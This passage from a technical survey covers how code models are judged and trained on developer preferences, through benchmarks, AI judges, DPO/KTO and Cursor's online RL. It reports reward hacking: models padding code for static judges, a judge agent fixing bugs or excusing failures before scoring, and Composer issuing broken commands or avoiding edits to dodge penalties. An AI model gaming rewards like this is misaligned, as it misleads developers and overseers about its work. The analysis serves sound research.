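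The sample is also small, at thirty models, and the correlations depend heavily on one of them, Claude 3 Haiku, which has the lowest rating and the lowest test score. Without it, they fall to about 0.54 for tests, 0.67 for instructions and 0.69 for the best mixture, so adding the test score to the instruction score hardly improves the correlation. The instruction scores still carry information about the ratings that these test scores lack.

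On the practical tasks, instruction scores vary about twice as much between models as test scores do (the standard deviations are 6.6 and 3.2 points). Even at a weight of α = 0.4, instruction scores therefore account for more of the difference between models in the mixed score than test scores do. The weight should not be read as meaning that instructions make up 40% of what voters care about.

On the contest problems, by contrast, tests alone tracked the ratings better than instructions alone. The researchers conclude that users value instructions more in everyday programming and correctness more in contests. But they compared both benchmarks with the same LMArena ratings, so the results can't show a difference between two kinds of user or task. The contest tests may just be better at separating strong models from weak ones. Pass rates ranged from 22% to 85% on the contest problems, but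 only from 38% to 53% on the practical tasks.

A correlation across models doesn't show why any voter preferred an answer. Newer and larger models tend to pass more tests, follow more instructions and win more votes, but they also differ in other ways that voters may notice. The LMArena voters typed their own requests and never saw the 30 instructions. To find out whether following instructions wins votes, someone would have to check how often voters chose the answer in each pair that followed their instructions more fully.

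### Instructions written by developers

Vibe Checker's instructions come from rules that a linter could already enforce. For *CODEALIGNBENCH*, Mehralian, Shar and colleagues (2025) collected instructions from developers instead. They showed 30 developers pairs of Python, Java or JavaScript programs that both passed the tests, and asked which they preferred, without suggesting any criteria. The developers then wrote instructions for turning the other program into the one they preferred. Five pairs appeared twice, and the researchers excluded anyone whose choices were inconsistent.

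The researchers used language models to help sort the answers into a catalogue of 228 instructions. A linter could check some of them, such as removing unused imports, but others need more judgement, such as adding comments to complex logic. One instruction is to consolidate duplicate logic, which is the flaw in Program B. The problems the developers saw came from programming contests, which probably explains why the catalogue includes requests for dynamic programming or faster input and output.

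Every instruction in the catalogue comes with one check for whether it applies to a given program and another for whether the revised program follows it. A request to avoid recursion, for example, makes sense only if the program uses recursion. Either check can be a fixed rule or an LLM judge (a language model that assesses the code). To test the judge, two of the researchers assessed 30 cases themselves, and its verdict matched theirs in 26. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement could be from about 70% to 95%.

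In CodeAlignBench, models followed instructions more often when they received them after writing a first program than when they received them with the problem. In Python, for example, GPT-5 followed 90% of the instructions given after the first program and 74% of those given with the problem. This agrees with Vibe Checker's result for instructions given one at a time. However, CodeAlignBench scores only whether the model followed the instruction, so it can't show how many working programs the revisions broke.

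The two benchmarks have nearly opposite weaknesses. Vibe Checker's checks are dependable, but it gives little evidence that developers want what those checks enforce. Its default limit is two branches per function, whereas Ruff's own default is twelve, according to Astral. Vibe Checker recommends strict limits to make short tasks challenging, which is reasonable for comparing models, but few developers would set such a limit for a whole project. CodeAlignBench starts from real preferences, but checking many of them requires a fallible judge.

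Turning a comment on one program into an instruction for many also loses some precision. In one of the paper's examples, the comment is a request to rename `get_y` to `get_height`. Software can check this with a simple search, but the request applies to only one program. The general version, "use more descriptive names", applies to almost any program, but no simple search can check it.

### Names, conventions and the size of a change

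Instructions work best as automatic checks when they concern something visible in the text of a program, such as line length, comment format or the functions it calls. A linter can check that a name is lowercase and longer than one letter, but it can't tell that `recent_orders` would be a misleading name for a function that returns only cancelled orders, because that depends on what the function means to the people who use it.

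A count of linter warnings doesn't measure overall quality either. *Beyond Functional Correctness* (2026) compared model-written programs that passed their tests with programs that failed. The passing programs were often longer, and longer programs have more places where a warning can occur. After the researchers adjusted for length, several differences between the two groups shrank or reversed.

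*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) describes software that helps turn a project's documentation into machine-checkable policies on code conventions, commits and documentation. Agents often didn't know the policies because, even when told to search for them, they did so in only 28.9% of runs. Giving agents the policies in advance raised the compliance rate by an average of 8.75%, which suggests that not knowing the rules is only part of the problem. The checks cover only what the project has written down, and maintainers may expect more than that.

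Developers also want a change to be no larger than necessary. When researchers know the smallest possible repair, they can measure how far a model's edit exceeds it. *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measured this and found that models often rewrote far more than the bug required. Such a rewrite can pass every test, but a reviewer has to read all of it. Telling the model to preserve the original code reduced the excess substantially for most models, so models can often follow this preference once someone states it.

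In a real project, nobody knows the smallest acceptable change in advance. Agents change more lines than the human developers did, according to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026), but on SWE-bench Verified, 61% of the extra lines were tests and another 13% were documentation. Many maintainers would welcome those additions. On another benchmark, DeepSWE, 58% of the extra edits were to the code itself. A limit on changed lines would count tests and documentation the same as extra code, and might teach a model to leave out tests.

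Fit with a project's design is harder still to check, because somebody has to decide what the design requires in each case. In the FrontierCode task about warnings, a person who knew the project could say that every line of a warning had to go through `LOG_WARNING()`, and software could then look for lines that didn't. The shop could require the recent-orders function to call the existing sorting helper. That check would accept Program A and reject Program B, but it would also reject a program that avoided the helper for a good reason, such as letting the database return the orders already sorted.

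## Using AI judges in place of developers

Collecting developers' preferences is slow. Zhuo and colleagues needed five months to gather the 4,731 votes behind BigCodeArena's ranking. Training DeepSeek-R1 would have used that many judgements in ten steps. Many researchers therefore ask a language model to judge code in a developer's place. Such a judge can look at a web page or assess readability, which tests can't do, but its verdicts are useful only if they match those of the developers it replaces.

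### Four kinds of judge

A prompted LLM judge is a general-purpose model with written instructions. In one set-up by Zhuo and colleagues, it receives a request and two programs, along with each program's output and a screenshot. The instructions give most weight to whether the code implements every requested feature, and also list efficiency, readability and the user interface as criteria. The judge answers "A", "B" or "Tie" and explains its choice in a paragraph.

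A rubric judge scores a program against a written list of criteria. For a web page showing a shop's recent orders, the criteria might be that the newest order comes first and that a customer without orders sees a message. An interactive judge also uses a rubric, but software first operates the program and records what happens.

A reward model learns from recorded preferences. It takes a request x and a program y and returns a number r(x, y). The usual training objective applies the Bradley-Terry formula from the arenas to single programs instead of whole models. If developers preferred program y₁ to program y₂, training adjusts the reward model to reduce

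loss = −ln [ exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) ]

The fraction is the predicted probability that y₁ wins. If both programs get the same score, the probability is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If y₁ scores two points higher, the loss falls to 0.13, and if it scores two points lower, the loss rises to 2.13.

| Judge | Input | Output | Training for the job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted LLM judge | Request, two programs, sometimes their results | A, B or tie | Usually none |
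| Rubric judge | Request, code, screenshots, checklist | A score for each item | Usually none |
| Interactive judge | The same, plus a record of the program in use | A score based on the checklist | Usually none |
| Reward model | Request, one program | One number | Learns to give preferred programs higher scores |

### How often judges match people's votes

Zhuo and colleagues turned their votes into BigCodeReward, a test for judges. They prompted 15 LLMs to act as judges. The test counts "both bad" as a tie, which leaves three possible answers, so random guessing would be right about 33% of the time.

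When the judges saw only the code, the best one, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched 59.7% of the votes. When they also saw the results of running it, the best was Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model that can read images, with 66.2%. Thirteen of the 15 judges improved, by 1.7 to 9.2 percentage points. Seeing the results may not explain all of the improvement, because the instructions also changed. Judges who saw only the code were told to focus on code quality, structure and theoretical correctness, which may not be what the voters cared about.

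The other two judges got worse. InternVL3-78B's accuracy fell from 57.3% to 46.8%, and the smaller InternVL3 model's from 55.9% to 48.0%. Both did worse on web pages, games and diagrams but better on problem-solving tasks, where the results are more often plain text. The screenshots may have interfered with their judgments.

Even the best judge did worse than the two programmers who rechecked some of the votes and agreed with more than 80% of them. The comparison may favor the programmers, though, because their sample probably contained few ties. Zhuo and colleagues also report kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, and its values imply a chance agreement of about 50%, which is what one would expect if there were only two possible answers.

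The AI judges seem to have been bad at recognising ties. The F1 score, averaged over the three possible answers, was 56.8% for the best judge and only 48.9% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, although it matched 64.1% of the votes when it saw the results. An average F1 so far below the accuracy usually means that a judge rarely gets one of the less common answers right.

The judges also had less information than the voters, who could click through an application while the judges saw only its initial screenshot. The votes don't measure how well code fits into an existing project, so BigCodeReward can't show whether a judge would notice a poor fit. All 15 judges date from 2025 or earlier, and newer models may do better.

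### Good rankings from unreliable verdicts

*The Verification Horizon* describes a test of a rubric judge on 671 web-development tasks, with answers from eight models. Each task's checklist had about 26 items on average. More than a third were about whether the page worked, and the rest covered matters such as content, appearance and layout. The judge read the source code, looked at screenshots and scored each item from 0 to 10. The Qwen team tried two of its own models as the judge, each with a default and a stricter prompt, and compared the results with human annotations.

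| Judge model | Prompt | Rank correlation with people | Agreement on single comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Default | 0.810 | 40.4% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Strict | 0.810 | 41.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Default | 0.905 | 34.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | Strict | 0.905 | 36.1% |

The judges ranked the eight models in nearly the same order as people did, but they agreed with people on less than half of the individual comparisons. Ties probably explain much of this low agreement, because a judge that usually picked the wrong winner should produce a roughly reversed ranking.

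In its account of the experiment, the team doesn't explain how it counted ties. If the person and the judge agree only when they give the same verdict (A, B or tie), every tie that only one of them calls is a disagreement. Suppose people called half of the comparisons ties and the judge, which combines about 26 scores, almost never did. The judge could then agree with people at most about 50% of the time, and an agreement of 40% would mean that it picked the same winner as people in about 80% of the comparisons where people chose one. But if neither called many ties, 40% would be a bad result.

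The published figures aren't enough to tell which is closer to the truth. The eight models' answers to 671 tasks form 18,788 pairs, but the team reports only 15,698 comparisons, so it may have dropped some ties. The stricter prompt spread the scores more widely and raised agreement by one or two points, which would make sense if some of the disagreements were cases where the judge called a tie.

Averaging over many tasks also helps a judge rank models correctly. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y on 70% of tasks, and the judge matches their choice 60% of the time, with random errors. The judge will then choose X on 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54% of tasks. Over 671 tasks, it will rank X above Y about 98% of the time. However, averaging doesn't remove an error that always favours the same model, such as a bias towards long answers.

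For a leaderboard, rank correlation matters most, although its margin of error is wide with only eight models. For training, agreement on single comparisons matters more. GRPO compares several attempts at one task, so if the judge puts them in the wrong order, training reinforces the worse program. Random errors partly cancel out over many tasks in training too, but they slow learning. Qwen3.6-Max had the higher rank correlation but the lower agreement on single comparisons, so the better judge for a leaderboard isn't necessarily the better one for training.

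### Longer code and judges that click

A judge that works from code and screenshots can't check whether a menu opens or a form rejects a bad address. The interactive judge in *The Verification Horizon* checks this in three stages. First, a model reads the checklist and a description of the page, then writes a complete list of actions, such as clicking a button or filling in a form. A program then carries out these actions in a real browser and records the results. Finally, a judge model scores frames from the recording, together with the source code, against the checklist. Planning every action in advance takes less compute than letting an agent decide each step as it goes, and makes one wrong step less likely to lead to others.

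The Qwen team used this judge and two static ones, which didn't operate the page, as rewards in reinforcement learning. With the static judges, the model learned to write more and more CSS and JavaScript (the code that controls a page's appearance and behaviour), because longer code earned higher scores. With the interactive judge, the length stayed stable and the model did better on test tasks, probably because extra code doesn't help if a button still fails when the judge clicks it. The interactive judge still sees the source code, so a model might learn to get higher scores from it with code that does nothing. The evidence is training curves from one company.

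The team also had an intermediate version of Qwen3.7-Plus write four answers to each task, kept the one that the interactive judge preferred, and trained the model on those answers. The model's score rose from 78 to 84 in a human evaluation and from 1509 to 1545 Elo points on an automatic benchmark, QwenWebBench. The human evaluation is better evidence because QwenWebBench appears to use the same interactive judge that selected the training data. The 36-point Elo gain is also not much larger than the variation between repeated runs, which reached 30 points for one model.

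### Judging whole projects

When a model builds an entire project from a description, nobody can list in advance everything that might go wrong. *The Verification Horizon* describes a judge for such tasks that is itself a coding agent. The judge breaks the description into requirements, examines and runs the code, and gives an overall score. The Qwen team checked the judge on 104 projects, with up to four programs for each, by comparing its scores with the results of existing test suites.

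At first the agent often read the code without running it. It also sometimes fixed bugs in a program before scoring it, or excused failed tests. The team rewrote the instructions several times to stop this. Between the first and fourth revisions, the share of tasks on which the agent picked the program with the best test results rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth revision, with longer lists of rules and prohibited commands, lowered it to 59.6%.

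Different kinds of training need different things from a judge. When a judge selects programs for a model to imitate, it mainly has to reject the bad ones. It can discard some good programs too, as long as enough remain. In reinforcement learning, the judge must rank attempts correctly and give them clearly different scores. If it gives every attempt the same low score, the model learns nothing.

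The judge helped only moderately in selecting solutions for training. Training on 9,139 solutions that the judge had scored at least 8 raised the model's score on the team's evaluation from 11.4 to 23.5, compared with 21.6 for training on the same number of randomly chosen solutions. Training for longer on all 19,050 available solutions, without the judge, gave 24.8. The judge therefore reduced the amount of training needed but didn't produce the best model. Because the team used test results as its standard, the experiment can't show whether the judge notices faults that tests miss.

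### Scoring one quality at a time

An overall score doesn't show the reasons for a preference. If Program A scores higher than Program B, a developer can't tell whether the difference comes from B's duplicated code or just A's shorter text. *Themis* (2026) describes reward models that take a criterion as part of their input. The criteria for code are correctness, readability and maintainability, speed, memory use, and security. Such a model should score A and B similarly on correctness but A higher on maintainability. According to *Themis*, specifying the criteria improves reward models. It also lets a company decide how much each quality should count.

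Other reward models specialise in one quality. *SecCodePRM* (2026) presents one for security. It is a process reward model, so it can score code step by step instead of only when it is finished. In one test, it ranked 20 candidate programs for each task, and the researchers kept the top one, three or five. These were more likely to include a program that was both correct and secure than the top candidates ranked by the probability the code-writing model had assigned them. They were also more likely to include a correct program, so the gain in security didn't reduce correctness in this test.

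### When models set the standard

Some benchmarks rank models by an AI judge's choices and treat the result as a measure of human preference. *Evaluating and Aligning CodeLLMs on Human Preference* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, December 2024) introduced an early one, CodeArena, which is unrelated to LMArena's later Code Arena. People wrote and checked its 397 questions, but GPT-4o compared each model's answer with one from GPT-4 Turbo. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed the second time, so that any bias towards the first answer wouldn't help either model.

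CodeArena did reveal differences that tests missed. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct and the researchers' own model, Qwen2.5-SynCoder, both averaged about 79% on tests in eight programming languages. In CodeArena, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct beat GPT-4 Turbo on 68.9% of questions, while Qwen2.5-SynCoder did so on only 49.2%. Yang and colleagues argue that users are dissatisfied when a model returns code without an explanation. That is plausible, but GPT-4o's choices can't show it unless they are compared with users' choices.

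GPT-4o also judged its own answers, which won on 69.1% of questions. It judged Qwen2.5-SynCoder too, and the final stage of that model's training used text written by GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues report that this stage brought a large improvement, but we can't tell from GPT-4o's scores whether the model became more helpful or learned to write the kind of answer that GPT-4o favours.

Zhuo and colleagues took more care with AutoCodeArena, an automatic version of their arena. For each of 600 prompts, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges a model's program against one by GPT-4.1. They had first measured how often this judge matched human votes (62.2% when it saw the results), and they left it out of the ranking in case it favoured its own answers. GPT-5 came first, and Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 shared second place. The judge could still have favoured related models from the same company, though the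 ranking doesn't show that it did.

Agreement between judges can hide errors that they share. In *The Verification Horizon*, two AI judges, Qwen3.7-Plus and Qwen3.6-Max, ranked eight models. Their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.93 by Kendall's measure, which is based on how many pairs of models two rankings put in the same order. Eight models make 28 pairs, so the judges differed on only one. Compared with people's ranking, Qwen3.7-Plus put four pairs in the wrong order (a correlation of 0.714) and Qwen3.6-Max put three (0.786). Because the judges differed on only one pair, Qwen3.7-Plus must have made all three of Qwen3.6-Max's errors too, and comparing the judges with each other would not have revealed them.

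Only a comparison with people's choices can reveal such errors, and the comparison has to be repeated as models change. The Qwen team warns that a judge calibrated on weak models may fail to tell good programs apart. BigCodeReward's votes, for example, are all about programs from older models. A judge that can spot a broken page from one of those models may help little when both pages work and the developer's choice depends on subtler differences.

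## Training models on developers' choices and feedback

When a model is trained on an AI judge's estimates of what developers prefer, the judge's errors affect what the model learns. A company that has recorded which programs developers chose, or how they reacted to a model's work, can also train a model directly on those records. One common method needs pairs of programs, and another needs only single programs marked good or bad. Both work with labels from any source, and in much of the research on code the labels don't come from developers.

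### A training pair

Suppose the shop's developer has seen Programs A and B and prefers A. A training pair then has three parts:

- the request, which asks for a function that returns a customer's most recent orders
- the preferred program, A, which calls the existing sorting helper
- the rejected program, B, which repeats the helper's code

Unlike a test-based reward, the pair records that the developer wanted A.

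Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) ignores B and makes the model more likely to write A. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses both. For a request x, a preferred program y₁ and a rejected program y₂, it adjusts the model to reduce

loss = −ln σ( β × [ ln(π(y₁|x) / π_ref(y₁|x)) − ln(π(y₂|x) / π_ref(y₂|x)) ] )

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model writes program y for request x, and π_ref(y|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model made before this training. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. The positive number β sets how strongly the loss responds to changes in the probabilities. This is the loss used to train a reward model, except that β ln(π/π_ref) replaces the learned score, so DPO needs no separate reward model.

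At the start, the model and its copy are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If training makes A twice as likely and B half as likely, the expression in square brackets becomes ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. But the loss depends only on the difference between the two logarithms, so it would be just as low if A became half as likely and B fell to an eighth of its original probability.

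*Learning to Align Human Code Preferences* (Yin, Ni and colleagues, 2025) shows where the lost probability can go. It gives an example of a model with three possible answers, which here can be the shop's programs. The model starts out writing Program A 30% of the time, Program B 20%, and Program C, which has the canned answer for customer 17, 50%. The only training pair labels A as better than B. The DPO loss is zero if the model writes A 20% of the time, C 80% and never B, even though it then writes A less often than it did at the start. The pair contains no information about C. The SFT loss, by contrast, reaches its minimum only when the model always writes A.

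The researchers saw a similar effect in real training runs. DPO lowered the probability of both the preferred and the rejected programs, and that probability moved to the output that was already most likely. Whether this helps depends on how good that output was.

### Labels without pairs

Developers at work rarely judge two programs for the same request. They usually see one and react to it. KTO, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, can learn from such reactions because it needs only a label of good or bad for each program. *The Verification Horizon* gives a form of it that starts from the same logarithm as DPO:

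r = ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

loss for a good program = −λ_good × σ(β(r − z))

loss for a bad program = −λ_bad × σ(β(z − r))

The reference point z is a running average of r over recent training examples, and the two λ values set the weights of good and bad labels. If the developer marks A as good, training raises its r above the average. If another developer marks B as bad, training lowers its r below the average, even if nobody compared the two programs. Because σ is nearly flat at both ends, a program whose r is already far from z has little further effect on training, which limits the damage from a wrong label.

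### Six preferences defined by software

Yin and colleagues compared SFT, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO on six kinds of preference, which they grouped by whether anyone can verify that a solution is the best possible. They consider this possible for correctness, security and "code smells" (signs of poor structure), because a program that passes every test can't score any higher. For efficiency, complexity and conciseness, a better solution may exist that nobody has found. They expected SFT to be enough for the first group, and DPO to help with the second by moving the model beyond the examples it had copied.

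They trained six models with 1 billion to 7 billion parameters, using problems from programming contests. The table shows how they chose the preferred program in each pair and for how many of the six models each method came out ahead.

| Preference | Preferred program | SFT ahead | SFT then DPO ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Did better on the tests | 5 | 0 (one tie) |
| Security | Had no inserted vulnerability | 3 | 3 |
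| Code smell | Had no warning from the linter Pylint | 6 | 0 |
| Efficiency | Used the fewest processor instructions | 2 | 4 |
| Complexity | Had the fewest independent paths | 5 | 1 |
| Conciseness | Had the fewest tokens | 2 | 4 |

Security scores come from a separate benchmark. Every other row shows the share of 500 test problems on which at least one of five programs succeeded. To succeed, a program had to pass the tests and, for the last four rows, also meet the preference.

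SFT beat DPO alone in all 36 comparisons. The results of adding DPO after SFT only partly support the researchers' conclusion that the combination is best for efficiency, complexity and conciseness. SFT alone did better on complexity for five of the six models, and the four models that gained efficiency from adding DPO improved by 0.2 or 0.4 percentage points, which is one or two problems out of 500.

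Among programs that pass the tests, the combination produced a higher share of concise programs for all six models and a higher share of efficient ones for five. This advantage shrinks or disappears when failing programs count too. The researchers suggest that DPO can reduce the number of correct programs, which would explain the difference.

They also propose a method that mixes the two losses. It relies on SFT while the preferred answers are still unlikely and shifts towards DPO as those answers become more probable. The method beat SFT followed by DPO in 14 of 18 comparisons on efficiency, complexity and conciseness, but it usually solved fewer problems than SFT when the goal was correctness or clean code.

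The "human code preferences" in the title are measurements that the researchers selected, not choices that developers made between the programs in these pairs. Some of the measurements are doubtful proxies for what people want. For example, the shortest program isn't always the one a developer would like to maintain.

### Correctness and quality in small models

Sivapiran and Uddin (2026), in *Reward-Free Code Alignment from Pretrained or Fine-Tuned LLM*, show the problem with measuring conciseness by length. They print two versions of a function that finds the longest prefix shared by several words. The version they call readable uses full names such as `shortest_string`, and the one they call unreadable fits the same steps into fewer characters with names like `s` and `m`. A rule that prefers fewer tokens would probably choose the unreadable version.

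The study tests whether preference training works better for correctness or for other qualities, and which model to start from. It used five base models, which have learned only to continue text, and five versions of the same models already trained to follow instructions. Each went through SFT and then either DPO or BoNBoN, which trains a model to imitate the best of several attempts and favour it over the worst.

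Each model generated its own training data by writing several answers to a task. Software ran the answers, then picked one that passed as the preferred answer and one that failed as the rejected answer. For the quality data, the researchers changed the prompts to ask about readability, style, efficiency, explanations or following instructions. They don't describe a separate step for picking the more readable or better explained answer, so some of these pairs may differ mainly in whether the code works.

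Results for the Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters were mixed. DPO raised the share of HumanEval problems that its base version solved at the first attempt from 37.2% to 53.0%, but lowered it from 61.0% to 56.1% for the version already trained to follow instructions. With the quality data, an AI judge's score for that second version rose from 5.42 to 6.53 out of 10. The strongest model on quality, a version of Qwen2.5-Coder, stayed at about 7.6.

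Training improved the instruction-following models by an average of 4.9% on correctness and 10.6% on quality, so Sivapiran and Uddin recommend starting with quality. Their largest gain, 75%, came from a base version of CodeLlama that rose only from 0.48 to 0.84 on the ten-point scale. The instruction-following version of CodeLlama got worse on quality with both methods.

The paper is also inconsistent about how often training helped. Its summary says that correctness improved in 51% of cases for the instruction-following models, but its results section reports improvement in only 15.8% and decline in 47.4%. The researchers used separate data to train for correctness and quality, but they don't report whether improving one worsened the other.

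GPT-3.5 gave the quality scores. The researchers compared its scores with human ratings of 200 answers, and 85% were within three points. Three points is a wide margin on a ten-point scale, though averaging over 500 problems reduces the effect of random errors. Sivapiran and Uddin acknowledge that the five qualities come from software engineering practice and are proxies for code quality, not developers' own preferences.

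### Feedback from engineers at work

*The Verification Horizon* describes training on what developers said to a coding assistant. The Qwen team collected conversations in which senior software engineers at its company used the assistant for daily work such as fixing bugs, adding features and designing systems. The data set contains 125,528 sessions and 535,737 rounds, where a round is one message from an engineer and the assistant's complete response. Half of the sessions ended within three rounds.

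An AI judge, Qwen 3.6 Plus, read each of the engineers' replies and labelled it as positive, negative or neutral towards the assistant's previous response. The engineers didn't rate anything themselves. The judge had to quote the engineer's words as evidence and choose neutral when in doubt. An error message from running the assistant's code counted as negative, but it was neutral if the assistant had asked to see it to diagnose a problem. "Okay" followed by an unrelated request was also neutral, because it might only have meant that the engineer wanted to move on.

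Excluding the opening requests, 76.6% of the replies were neutral, 20.0% (about 82,000) were negative and 3.5% were positive. The judge found only 9,253 cases suitable as training pairs, in which an engineer rejected something and then accepted a correction. Daily work therefore provides much less training data for DPO than for KTO.

The judge also recorded a reason for each negative reply. Most concerned errors in carrying out the work (56.6%) or misunderstandings (21.1%), followed by omissions (8.9%), unrequested changes (6.3%), slow or roundabout work (4.9%) and poor communication (2.1%). When several reasons applied, the judge had to put errors in carrying out the work first, so these figures probably understate the other complaints. One engineer asked why the assistant had created a new method instead of using the one written specially for the purpose, which is close to the complaint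 a developer might have about Program B.

A separate label records whether the judge considers the engineer's reaction fair. In one example from the judge's instructions, a user is angry that the assistant can't read a file, but another program on the user's computer has locked it. The reply is still labeled negative, since that is what the user expressed, but the team can give it less weight or leave it out. In another example, a user approves a function after looking only at its first line. The function calls itself and never stops, so the approval must not be used as a good example.

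The AI judge rated 98.9% of the reactions reasonable, and about 0.8% of the negative ones unfair to the assistant. These figures measure how often the judge disagreed with the engineers, not how often the engineers were wrong. The judge saw the assistant's messages but only summaries of its actions, such as editing files or running commands, so it may have missed bugs in code that an engineer accepted. As a check, the team notes that the average share of negative replies was 60.8% in failed sessions and 7.6% in successful ones. But the same judge decided which sessions had failed, using the same conversations.

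### Three ways to learn from the labels

The team compared three training methods on these conversations. Plain SFT teaches the model to reproduce all of the assistant's responses, including those the engineers rejected. Reweighted SFT multiplies the loss by 1.2 for responses with positive labels, 1.0 for neutral ones and 0.8 for negative ones, so the model still learns to imitate rejected responses, but less strongly. Span-KTO applies the KTO loss to each response with a positive or negative label and plain SFT to the neutral ones. It is the only one of the three methods that pushes the model away from rejected responses.

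Discarding the rejected responses, by giving them a weight of zero, made the model worse. The average score on three versions of SWE-bench fell from 41.8% with plain SFT to 37.2%. A weight of 0.5 lowered it further, to 35.1%, but a weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. The team's explanation is that rejected responses still contain much worth learning. A response that ends in a bug may include a sensible search of the project and many correct commands. That doesn't explain why a weight of 0.5 did worse than zero, so chance may account for part of the pattern.

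Span-KTO averaged 47.8% on the same three benchmarks. On SWE-bench Verified it scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% for plain SFT and about 55.2% for reweighted SFT, and on the multilingual version it gained 7.8 points over plain SFT. The largest gain came on Aone-bench, the company's internal benchmark, where the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%. Reweighting alone achieved almost the whole gain on OctoBench, which tests how well an agent follows the instructions of the software it runs in. Plain SFT scored 62.3% there, reweighted SFT 67.0% and Span-KTO 67.4%.

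All three methods used the same conversations, so the differences come from how they used the labels. The exact size of the gain is less certain, because the team reports the best saved version of each model and chose β by comparing benchmark scores. With the other two values of β the team tried, Span-KTO averaged 45.5% and 43.8%. Both are above plain SFT, but 43.8% is below the best result for reweighted SFT.

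Three of the five benchmarks measure success by running tests, so the results show that engineers' reactions can teach a model to write code that passes more tests. They are weaker evidence that engineers would like its work better. An AI judge provided some evidence on that by scoring the models' attempts at SWE-bench Verified on six kinds of behaviour. On tasks the models failed to solve, Span-KTO scored 34.5% higher than plain SFT for efficiency and 26.5% higher for communication. The model apparently wasted fewer attempts and explained its difficulties more clearly, which a pass/fail reward would not have taught it directly. On solved tasks, the improvements were at most 6.8%. A trial with the engineers themselves would be more convincing.

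### Accepting and rejecting suggestions

The company behind the editor Cursor trains on what its users do. Its Tab model suggests the next edit as a developer types, and the developer can press Tab to accept. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explains the reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If p is the chance that the user will accept, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

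0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and possible jumps to other places in the code.

The training method requires data from the current version of the model, so Cursor released new versions to users throughout the day. Each round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If users typed as much as before, they therefore accepted almost the same number of suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The main benefit was fewer unwanted interruptions. Developers may well value that, but the figures don't show that the code they accepted was any better.

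Even a simple record of which suggestions developers accept requires a decision about how to count no response. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source version of this kind of training. The system records a rejection if the user makes another edit or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds, so a developer who spends twelve seconds reading a good suggestion counts as having rejected it. Users of Copilot Arena typically took nine seconds to accept the lower of two completions, so a ten-second limit could mislabel the responses of many careful readers.

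### Edits that stay in the project

Cursor later applied the same approach to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company turns users' responses into rewards and can release an improved version as often as every five hours. Before each release, Cursor runs the new version on its own benchmarks to catch serious declines in performance.

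In a trial with real users that compared versions of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the project 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. These measures are closer to what developers want than a test score is. But the gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues give neither the number of users nor a margin of error. The company is also reporting on its own product.

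Composer also learned to avoid bad rewards. At first, Cursor discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command. The agent learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded attempts weren't penalized. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later the agent began asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. Such questions can help when a request is vague, but nothing in the reward limited them, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward formula.

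Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with when real people are using the results, because they will complain. This is plausible when an agent avoids its work, because users notice that at once, but less convincing for faults that users don't see.

### Silence, unread code and late defects

A developer may keep an edit because they like it, because nobody has read it, or because replacing it isn't worth the trouble. They may revert it because the code was faulty, because the agent misunderstood the request, or because they changed their mind. A manual correction is more informative. If the shop's developer accepts Program B and then replaces the copied code with a call to the helper, the two versions form a training pair, and the difference between them shows what was wrong. But if the developer edited the code because the shop's requirements had changed, the difference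 doesn't show a fault in the original code.

In its instructions to the judge, the Qwen team recognises that silence isn't approval, because a user who asks for another feature without mentioning the last one may never have looked at it. Yet Span-KTO trains the model to reproduce responses labelled neutral, which make up about three-quarters of the total. It therefore treats a response that nobody commented on as good enough to imitate.

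Unread code is a growing problem for training on developers' choices. At the software company that He and colleagues followed, people reviewed a shrinking share of pull requests. If developers elsewhere also read less of what an agent writes, acceptance will depend more on how far they trust the agent and less on the code. A model trained on acceptance could then be rewarded for work that only looks finished.

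Feedback can also come too early to reflect some defects. Most of Composer's tasks are short, and Cursor receives feedback within an hour of a suggested edit. Users will usually notice a broken button in that time. But the flaw that lets one customer of the shop see another's orders may not appear for months, and by then the model will have learned from the user's acceptance of the code. Even the 90 days over which Kraishan looked for reverts can be too short to catch such defects. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer without supervision, and users to give clearer but less frequent feedback on complete results. Even then, a user who has just seen a finished feature can't report a defect that hasn't yet caused trouble.

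## How far developers agree with each other

The Qwen team and Cursor both train on the pooled reactions of many developers. If one developer rejects a kind of code that another accepts, the model gets contradictory feedback. How often this happens depends on how much developers agree about working programs that differ mainly in style or structure.

### 73 experts and four matters of taste

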